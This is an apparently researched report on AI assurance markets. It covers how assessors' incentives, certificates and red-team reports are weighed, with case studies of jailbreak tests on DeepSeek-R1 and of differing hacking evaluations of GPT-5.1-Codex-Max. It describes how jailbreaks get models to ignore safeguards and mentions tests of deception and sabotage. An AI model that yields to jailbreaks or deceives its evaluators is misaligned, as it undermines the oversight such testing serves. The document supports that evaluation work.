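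The Commission also has legal powers that the American task force lacks. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A bad result doesn't automatically lead to any of these measures, so officials have to decide whether it is serious enough to act on.

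The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then choose both the assessor and the question, instead of relying on what the developer arranged. The assessor would no longer need to please the developer, but the tests would be just as difficult. The Commission would also need staff who know what to ask and can judge the answers.

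## Can buyers rely on certificates and red-team reports?

Suppose 1,000 companies each ask an assessor to certify an AI product, and 200 of the products have a serious flaw. A strict assessor passes 20% of the flawed products and 95% of the sound ones, so 5% of the products it certifies are flawed. A lenient assessor passes 80% of the flawed products and 98% of the sound ones, so about 17% of the products it certifies are flawed. These figures are made up, but they show how much the value of a pass can depend on the assessor.

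| | Strict assessor | Lenient assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed products that pass (out of 200) | 40 | 160 |
| Sound products that pass (out of 800) | 760 | 784 |
| All products that pass | 800 | 944 |
| Share of passed products that are flawed | 5% | 17% |

A buyer who picks a product at random has a 20% chance of getting a flawed one. Choosing a product certified by the strict assessor cuts that to 5%, but choosing one certified by the lenient assessor barely changes it. If the two certificates look the same, the buyer can't tell which risk applies.

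The risk that remains after a product passes also depends on how common flaws are. If half of all products were flawed, about 17% of those that passed the strict assessor would be flawed. Buyers would then face about the same chance of a flawed product as they do with the lenient certificate in the example above, even though the strict certificate would have reduced their risk far more.

### How careful assessors lose business

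Makers of flawed products have reason to prefer a lenient assessor, but makers of sound products may prefer one too. Careful testing takes longer and probably costs more, and a company gets nothing for the extra money if buyers treat all certificates alike.

If each assessor starts with half the market, about 11.5% of all certified products are flawed, and buyers place the same moderate trust in every certificate. As clients leave the strict assessor, that share rises towards 17%. The strict assessor can either relax its standards or keep losing clients.

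Buyers could stop the decline if they knew which assessors were strict, because makers of sound products would then want those assessors' certificates. Pass rates are a poor guide to strictness, since even a strict assessor will pass most of its clients if they are unusually good. Buyers can learn more by comparing what several assessors find when they test the same system.

### Irregular and OpenAI on the same model

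In November 2025 Irregular and OpenAI both tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model on which METR based its six-month forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives both sets of results. Irregular compared the model with GPT-5, released three months earlier, on 41 challenges.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5 solved | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (18) | 17 | 17 |
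| Medium (17) | 11 | 9 |
| Hard (6) | 1 | 0 |
| All (41) | 29 | 26 |

Irregular concluded that the new model's hacking ability was similar to GPT-5's or slightly lower. A gap of three challenges could easily be luck.

OpenAI's own tests showed a large improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI reported results for both models on four simulated attacks on computer networks, and the new model passed all four after GPT-5 had failed them. It also did significantly better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws in web applications.

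A likely cause of the difference is compaction, which lets the model continue a long task after it has filled its context window (the amount of text it can work with at once). OpenAI let the model use up to ten context windows. Irregular had the software for compaction but not enough time to experiment with it, and OpenAI acknowledges that fuller use might have produced higher scores. Both companies tested the same final version of the model, so a late change to it can't explain the difference.

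OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each simulated attack, which may have contributed too. But the model still improved in the web application test, where only one attempt counted, so extra attempts can't be the whole explanation.

Other testers found that compaction helped less. Apollo Research saw a slight overall improvement on its tests of deception and sabotage, but worse results in some settings. The nonprofit METR saw no significant improvement on its tasks. Compaction may help more with hacking because hacking involves running many commands, whose long outputs quickly fill the context window. Rerunning Irregular's 41 challenges with full use of compaction would show whether compaction explains the gap.

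The two companies did agree about the model's level of ability. Irregular found no evidence that the model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI's safety advisers judged it below the company's "High" threshold for hacking. But progress appeared from Irregular's figures to have stalled since August, while OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold soon.

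OpenAI's view of the trend looks more accurate in hindsight. Irregular itself later reported that models were solving its hardest private tasks about 60% of the time by late autumn 2025, though those may not have been the same tasks. The finding of no improvement would have been a poor guide for a buyer deciding how much to spend on next year's defences. OpenAI's advisers recommended continuing to make sure that third-party tests draw out enough of a model's ability.

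### Five tests of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and security firms rushed to test it. Promptfoo, then still independent of OpenAI, noted that DeepSeek's description of the model gave no details of red-teaming, which left customers to assess the risk themselves.

Most of the firms tried jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Cisco published a test with University of Pennsylvania researchers on 31 January (Fortune, 2025). Bachwani (2025) reported the security company Qualys's results the same day in *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*. Holistic AI's *DeepSeek R1 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* (2025) followed on 5 February. HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* reported the findings of another firm, AppSOC.

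| Tester | Model tested | Test | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1 | 50 harmful requests, with an automated search for jailbreaks | 100% |
| AppSOC | R1 | Jailbreaks | 91% |
| Holistic AI | R1 | 37 jailbreak prompts | 68% |
| Qualys | Small model derived from R1 | 885 jailbreak attempts | 58% |
| Holistic AI | R1 | All 237 prompts, including harmless ones | 11% |

A fifth firm, Enkrypt AI, announced that R1 was "11x more likely" to generate harmful content. Buyers can't compare this ratio with the other results unless they know both underlying rates, which could be 11% and 1%, or 99% and 9%.

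The firms could all have reported their results accurately and still have arrived at such different numbers, because they measured different things.

Qualys tested a version of R1 with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the full R1 has 671 billion. DeepSeek made the smaller version by training a model from Meta's Llama family to imitate R1. Qualys explained this in its article but named only DeepSeek in the headline. A customer planning to use the full model would have learned little from the 58% figure.

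Holistic AI's 11% and 68% come from the same test. R1 answered 27 of 237 prompts unsafely (11%), including 25 of the 37 jailbreaks (68%). It gave only two unsafe answers to the other 200 prompts, half of which were plainly harmful requests. OpenAI's o1 gave no unsafe answers to the jailbreaks and five to the other prompts. So R1 was far easier to jailbreak, but it did no worse than o1 on the other prompts. A company that offers a chatbot to the public should worry about the 68%, while one with a few trusted users may care more about the two in 200.

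**The number of attempts.** Cisco counted a request as a failure if its program found any jailbreak that worked. A program that can keep trying will find more failures than a single attempt would. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt to get past a model's safeguards has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, at least one of five succeeds 41% of the time and at least one of 20 succeeds 88% of the time. The same model can therefore look fairly safe or almost defenceless, depending on the number of attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests get past the safeguards much more easily than others, but more attempts can only raise the failure rate.

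Cisco set the model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. This makes results easier to reproduce. However, customers often use a higher temperature, and a model may then sometimes comply with a request it refuses at zero.

**A person or program has to judge whether each answer is a failure.** Holistic AI had an AI model classify the answers and experts check its decisions. Cisco detected refusals automatically, and people verified the jailbreaks. Qualys used an AI judge for a further 891 tests, and the small model it tested failed 61% of them. Those tests covered 16 topics, including profanity and factual errors as well as violence, so a failure might be much less serious than a successful jailbreak. Judges can also disagree about an answer in which the model agrees to help but says nothing useful.

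Cisco and Holistic AI got very different results for o1. SecurityWeek reports that o1 failed 26% of Cisco's tests, while Holistic AI found no failures in 37 attempts. If o1 had a 26% chance of failing each of Holistic AI's prompts, independently, the chance of passing all 37 would be about one in 70,000, so luck can't account for the gap. Differences in the prompts and the number of attempts probably explain much of it. Cisco may also have tested an earlier version, since its description of its method names o1-preview.

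Cisco said R1's 100% failure rate contrasted "starkly" with other leading models. But apart from R1 and o1, the models' failure rates ranged from 36% to 96%, so at least one did almost as badly as R1. On a 50-prompt test, the gap between 96% and 100% is two prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 94% would fail all 50 about one time in 20.

Cisco and Holistic AI both found R1 easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's model, and a buyer can put some weight on that agreement. The percentages and finer rankings are much less reliable. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco study of leading closed models, found that single-message tests ranked the models differently from tests that continued over several messages.

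CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI red-teaming to testing a bank's security. Lockpicks may be essential for testing the doors, but they could arouse suspicion if the team is trying to talk its way past the staff. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the test may create a false sense of security. Similarly, a chatbot's jailbreak score is weak evidence of whether an agent with access to a company's files will delete the wrong ones.

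The firms also had something to sell. Cisco recommended third-party protection for AI applications and said its method resembled the one in its AI Defense product. Bachwani's article ended with an offer of a free trial, and Holistic AI's ended with an invitation to book a demonstration. Sales interests may have influenced which results they put in their headlines, but they don't explain why Holistic AI also published the reassuring 11%.

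Buyers would most like to know whether models with bad scores go on to cause more harm. They can't learn that from these reports, because the firms published them within about three weeks of R1's release. A fair study would need to compare products with similar uses and numbers of users, since a popular model can have more incidents even if it is safer, and to record which faults developers fixed after the tests.

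### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A red-team report describes how a system behaved under attack. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. According to ChannelLife Australia, such a system can include documenting how the organisation uses AI, identifying risks, setting controls, ensuring human oversight, and setting up review and accountability processes.

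Suppose a company that sells a customer-service chatbot applies for a certificate. The certifier might ask who approves new versions, read the minutes of the last risk review, and check whether anyone followed up on a few complaints. The certifier could do all this without sending the chatbot a message, so a developer with excellent records could still release a model that failed all 50 of Cisco's tests.

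The certificate can still be useful because it covers the company's procedures, which may stay relevant longer than test results. The company may replace the model inside its chatbot several times during a three-year contract, and each change makes earlier test results less relevant. A buyer who finds a fault in the second year will want someone at the company to be responsible for investigating it. The scope printed on the certificate also matters, because a company can have one part of its business certified and sell products from another.

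It is less clear how much good procedures improve the product. Kim and colleagues say there is little dialogue between research on auditing organisations' procedures and research on testing AI systems. Their assurance process examines both procedures and systems, but they don't try to show that better procedures cause better results. They rely on the widely accepted view that procedures shape how a system behaves, and say that proving it would require long-term studies across different fields.

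Accreditation gives the buyer some assurance about the certifier. *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the Australian certifier named in its title is one of four in the world accredited for the standard by JASANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand. Other countries have their own accreditation bodies, so the worldwide total of accredited certifiers is higher.

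Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. India's accreditation board, NABCB, checks certifiers against it using the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which includes rules on conflicts of interest. A certifier should not sell services such as risk management or an external data protection officer to the clients it certifies. It may teach public courses if it gives only generic, publicly available information. These rules stop certifiers from assessing their own work, but the client still pays the certifier's fee.

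### What a useful red-team report contains

In February 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, released *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*. It is meant to help buyers distinguish serious testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" services.

Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes warning signs of an unreliable vendor. Some vendors present stock jailbreaks as original work. Others promise complete coverage or one-click testing. Some examine only what a model writes and ignore the actions it can take through other software, even though those actions pose the most serious risks from AI agents.

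Better vendors design tests for the customer's own system and find problems nobody listed beforehand. Their tests run over several messages and cover systems that remember earlier sessions. They have people verify the most serious findings, and they explain in the report what each technical failure could mean for the business.

The table combines OWASP's criteria with what the DeepSeek tests show.

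| A useful report gives | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model and set-up | A small model that imitates R1 may behave differently from R1 |
| The number of attempts and the settings | A 10% failure rate can become 88% after 20 attempts |
| Separate results for each kind of test | An overall rate of 11% can hide a rate of 68% |
| The method for judging failures and rating their severity | An unexplained score can't be compared with anything |
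| Human checks of serious findings | An automatic judge may mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one |
| Records that let others repeat an attack | The customer can check whether a repair worked |
| Tests of the system's actions | An agent can do damage without writing anything harmful |

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single failed attack after a repair gives the customer only weak evidence that the repair worked. If the attack succeeded 30% of the time before the repair, it would fail a single retest 70% of the time even if nothing had changed. Ten failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, since that would happen less than 3% of the time if the success rate were still 30%.

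Cisco and Holistic AI met some of these standards. Both gave the number of prompts and had people check the results, and Cisco drew its prompts from a public collection. But they tested a general model for a general audience. A bank that put R1 behind its own filters and connected it to customer accounts would need a test of the whole system, because the filters might block most of Cisco's attacks and access to accounts would create risks that Cisco had no reason to test.

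Help Net Security adds that buyers should ask the vendor how long it keeps their data, who can see it, and whether it passes the data to other AI companies. Tests that might delete or change something should be isolated from real systems, given the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that someone checked the evidence. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up whose software automates compliance paperwork, of helping to produce reports whose evidence nobody had properly checked. The case mainly concerns SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. It does not involve tests of AI models, but buyers use SOC 2 reports much as they use AI certificates, and both depend on an outsider examining the company's evidence.

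DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that the start-up hosted web pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further allegations that some audits had their conclusions before the observation period ended, and that some reports marked controls as effective although evidence was missing. Auditors are meant to use the observation period to see whether the controls work, so a conclusion written before it ends can't rest on the full evidence.

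Delve denied the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, which said that the company does not issue reports and that licensed auditors test the controls independently and reach their own opinions. It described the allegedly fake evidence as templates for customers to review and change, and said similar wording across reports is expected when companies follow the same standards.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered free repeat audits, removed some firms from its network of auditors, and halted automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik still rejected the accusations as a mixture of fabrication and selective evidence, and said an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences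 and stolen its data. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve had disappeared from the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up investor.

The apology doesn't prove fraud, and stolen documents can be genuine. The dispute depends on what the auditors did, which can't be determined from the anonymous post or Delve's replies. But even as Delve describes it, the process has a weakness, because a draft report that customers can edit is prepared before the auditors do their independent testing. The draft may be only a template to be filled in with results, but an auditor in a hurry could sign it with few changes.

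A buyer can take some precautions without knowing who is right. The certificate or report should name the auditor, and the buyer can check with the accreditation or licensing body that the auditor is genuine. The buyer can then ask the auditor which evidence it examined and when. If buyers had routinely asked Delve's clients such questions, the clients would have had a strong reason to find out the answers themselves.

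### Why demand is weak

Few buyers insist on this kind of checking. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that companies still underuse independent assurance, and that regulation, liability and market expectations drive existing demand. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, expects demand to grow as people learn more about AI's risks and as the quality of assurance improves.

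The example of the two assessors shows why quality matters so much. Suppose a flawed product would cost a buyer $1 million. If there is a 20% chance that the product is flawed, the buyer's expected loss is $200,000. A certificate is worth the amount by which it reduces that expected loss.

| What the buyer knows | Chance of a flaw after a pass | Value of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor is strict | 5% | $150,000 |
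| The assessor could equally well be either | 11.5% | About $85,000 |
| The assessor is lenient | 17% | About $31,000 |

If a strict assessment adds $100,000 to a product's price, buyers should pay it only if they can tell that the assessor is strict. When they can't, the strict assessor loses a sale that would have benefited everyone involved. Weak demand may therefore reflect sensible doubts about the quality of certificates, as well as buyers' underestimation of AI's risks.

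This makes it hard for the market to improve by itself. Until buyers can recognise better testing, they have little reason to pay for it, so assessors have little reason to invest in it. Partnership on AI doesn't expect insurance to solve this soon, because insurers need a more developed assurance industry first.

Assessors also often struggle to get the systems and documents they need, according to Partnership on AI. It thinks pressure from buyers could persuade developers to give more access, but that governments may have to act more directly. A large buyer, such as a health service choosing between several suppliers, can make testing a condition of the contract. A small firm that wants to use a frontier model lacks that leverage and has to accept whatever the developer and its assessors choose to publish.

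## Which changes to payment, access and disclosure would improve the signals?

Many of the changes that people now propose for AI assurance have been tried in older audit markets. The best evidence comes from factories in India, where economists changed how auditors were assigned work and paid, then measured whether they reported the truth.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators,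 auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

In 2009 the researchers and the state's pollution regulator began a two-year experiment with 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
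|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Checks on the auditor | None in normal practice | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

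To compare the two systems, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. For particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

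The new system cut such false reports by 80%. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

Plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that helped run the trial, reports a 28% fall. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because much of it comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties if auditors reported honestly.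 In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. One clue is that reported pollution jumped under the new system at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors known for leniency would still win business despite the repeat readings. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, but J-PAL reports no measurement of how well the larger scheme works.

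AI resembles the Gujarat case only in part. Repeat readings in Gujarat used the same methods as the audits and came a median of ten days later. An AI developer may have changed its model by then, although it could keep a frozen copy for a second tester. Repeat tests would work well for checking how many hacking tasks a model can complete, but much less well for checking an opinion that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because no instrument can measure the true answer. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, all trained to do the same job. Only a few firms test frontier models, and a random draw might assign a specialist in deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses.

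### Who pays for credit ratings?

A credit rating agency grades the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. It may take years to find out whether a borrower repays, and most do, so credit ratings resemble opinions about catastrophic risk more than smoke readings do.

Investors paid for bond ratings until the rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970. Its competitor S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while it was the only one of the two charging issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, and it occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

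*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same changes and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to direct contracts, which encourage companies to share private information. Ratings could therefore have become both more favorable to the companies paying for them and better informed.

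That possibility matters for AI because testers badly need private information. Cutting every commercial tie between developers and testers could keep the testers honest but deprive them of that information. But testers don't have to be paid to get access. The nonprofit METR has obtained a great deal of it from Anthropic without charging a fee.

Charging the users of an assessment would also leave some bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings favoured the interests of the investors who were their clients. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the result. A hospital that has already bought an AI system may similarly hope for a favourable report on it.

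### Does competition make assessors more lenient?

Between 1997 and 2007, Fitch, a third credit rating agency competing with Moody's and S&P, grew from issuing fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry to about a third. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch had a larger share, ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher and S&P's ratings predicted default less well. In one analysis, companies with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely as companies with high ratings to default within three years when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was large.

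Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute part of this. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries, so the evidence from credit ratings is mixed.

Vehicle testing gives a clearer result. Chile's government decides how many firms may test vehicles in each area, and sometimes admits a new one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examined more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. When a competitor arrived, a vehicle's chance of passing at an existing firm rose by nearly ten percentage points. The pass rate for exhaust emissions rose from about 90% to 95%, so firms rejected half as many polluting cars. Some of the rise came at least six months before the competitor opened,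 which suggests that firms were already building a reputation for easy passes.

Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in these areas, but road accidents did not increase. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers still notice when their brakes are bad and have them repaired or drive more carefully. AI buyers may behave similarly. A bank wants to know whether a chatbot will lose it money, but has less reason to care whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a weapon. Competition between assessors is probably most dangerous when the harm would fall on people outside the contract.

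Earlier American studies found much smaller effects. Having a competitor in the same small postal area raised pass rates by 1.8 percentage points in California, and an extra competitor nearby raised them by less than 0.1 points in New York. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, which analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 sites, still found that stations with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. In Chile, most of the harm came from adding a second firm. Barahona and colleagues think the American markets were already so competitive that one more station made little difference.

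The Chilean study's preferred remedy is to let firms bid for the right to be the only tester in an area. This would be risky in AI, where testing methods are new and one firm's mistake could go unnoticed. When Irregular and OpenAI tested the same model in 2025, they disagreed about its progress, which exposed a likely weakness in elicitation. The study's second remedy would suit AI better. It keeps several firms but assigns each customer to one of them, and customers who want to switch pay a tax or trade permits.

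### The proposals for AI

People have proposed at least six ways to improve assessments of frontier models. Each removes some pressure on assessors and leaves some in place.

| Proposal | What it removes or reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing one developer's fee | Dependence on that developer for access |
| Licensed private verifiers | Assessments by unqualified firms | The developer's power to choose and pay |
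| Compulsory liability insurance | The reward for a lenient assessment | Indifference to losses above the policy limit |
| AI Assurance Levels | Confusion between shallow and deep audits | The developer's power to choose and pay |
| The AEF-1 standard | Control of the evaluator by the developer, and some hidden conflicts | Hopes of a job or of future access |
| Embedded evaluators | Late access and hurried tests | The developer's power to end the arrangement |

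### Pooled funding and public testing

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spends $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay about $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them between developers after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

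This comes close to the Gujarat system, but the funding would be less independent of developers. In the trial, the researchers raised the money themselves. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund, and developers could presumably stop contributing if they disliked the fund's choices. A few large contributors might have nearly as much influence over a voluntary fund as they have over the firms they now hire. A compulsory levy would fix most of this. The fund would also need the power to require access to models, because changing who pays assessors doesn't ensure that developers let them run tests.

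A government could instead do some of the work itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes, mostly in American industries. In aviation, public officials take a large part in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while officials supervise them. The paper recommends that public bodies be directly involved in the most safety-critical AI evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could audit governance and security under public supervision, with money from both taxpayers and industry.

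Public testers would not need repeat business from developers, but they would need staff, perhaps hundreds in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the nine regimes work, so their comparison is better evidence of how governments handle dangerous industries than of which approaches succeed.

### How a subsidy for audits can fail

Public and private funders have to decide which auditors deserve their money. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to show why this is hard when the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones.

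In the model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good testing tools. Good auditors catch unsafe developers 60% of the time, and bad ones never do. Developers can see which kind of auditor they face, and in the case that matters most, they develop AI safely under a good auditor and cut corners under a bad one. Good testing is expensive, so without extra payment a good auditor loses 1 unit and a bad one breaks even. The table shows what each would earn under different kinds of 1.2-unit payment.

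| Government payment | Good auditor earns | Bad auditor earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 for every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 for catching an unsafe developer | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 for every auditor, repaid if it missed an unsafe developer | 0.2 | 0 |

The flat subsidy fails because it pays good and bad auditors the same amount, so being a bad auditor is still more profitable. The bounty fails because a good auditor deters developers from behaving badly, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. Auditors then stop investing in their tools, and developers go back to cutting corners.

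Only the last scheme, which Bova and colleagues call a "Vigilant Incentive", makes good testing the better choice. The government pays for deterrence and takes the money back from auditors who let unsafe developers through. Gujarat's second-year fees worked similarly, since auditors earned less if their readings didn't match the repeat readings.

The scheme depends on the government discovering what the auditor missed, and the model assumes that it always does. By our calculation, a payment of 1.2 would favour good auditors only if the government found more than 83% of the misses (1 divided by 1.2). With a payment of 5, it would need to find more than 20%. But larger payments also keep strict auditors at work where the risks are small, which slows developers for little benefit.

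In AI, a missed capability may stay hidden for years. Repeat tests by a second assessor would help most with results that can be reproduced, such as hacking scores. The model also assumes that the government can force every developer to use an auditor. Its incentives work less well with ten AI firms than with fifty, and the frontier has fewer than ten leading developers.

### Licensed verifiers or compulsory insurance?

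Several American proposals would have the government set safety goals and license private companies, known as independent verification organisations, to certify that developers meet them. Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than specialists do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes three versions. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it.

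Licensing can exclude incompetent firms, and a verifier that might lose its licence has a reason to be careful. But under these proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Chile's vehicle testers also risked losing the right to operate, but competition still made them more lenient. Connecticut's five verifiers could face the same pressure to be lenient, especially if a certificate is valuable in court. A simple amendment would let the state assign the verifier and set the fee.

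AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. Developers would have to buy cover against the harm their models cause, and an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money. The insurer would therefore want accurate tests, and could charge careful developers less. None of the other proposals so directly replaces the incentive to please the client with a penalty for being wrong.

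Insurance works much less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the insurer's policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is $1 million, so the insurer has little financial reason to care about the other 99%. Insurers also pay only if a court holds the developer responsible, so the scheme depends on clear liability laws.

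Insurers would also have trouble setting the price. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, acknowledges that ways of measuring AI risk are still maturing and that most policies don't mention AI. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance, so acknowledging this goes against the company's commercial interest. Insurance looks more promising for common failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad advice, because insurers can learn from frequent claims.

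### Labels for the depth of an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which would tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more private information, relies less on the company's own statements and considers risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
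- AAL-3 would have auditors take still less for granted. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

The levels would prevent a developer from presenting a few days' work on a finished model as equal to a long investigation. The paper also proposes that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when those assumptions stop being true. A finding might lapse, for example, when the developer gives the model new tools. This suits AI better than a yearly certificate, which could stay valid after such a change.

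However, a level describes how deeply the auditor looked, which is little evidence that its conclusion is right. If developers choose their auditors, they can look for a lenient one at AAL-2 just as they can at AAL-1. Buyers still couldn't tell a lenient auditor's certificate from a strict one's, and may trust it more because of the label. The paper acknowledges this risk and recommends standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body with the power to discipline auditors. Several of its authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including Apollo Research and METR.

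### AEF-1 and its critics

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, bars a developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator testing its system. It also requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflicts that bear on its work.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard misses many ordinary conflicts. The standard's question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors." Someone who left the developer last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The answer was also no for an evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic who was discussing a job at Anthropic at the time. Bak-Coleman learned of those discussions from METR's own disclosures.

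The rule on control also has a gap, because it covers the developer under test but not its competitors. In April 2025, for example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't specify whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He also objects that the standard can't address evaluators' hopes of future access, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

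Other fields already have rules that address some of these gaps. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. Adding both rules to AEF-1 would take little effort. Some members already do more in other respects. Transluce, for example, promises to disclose any payment for an evaluation and to require the developer to do the same, including when the developer uses the result to satisfy a regulator.

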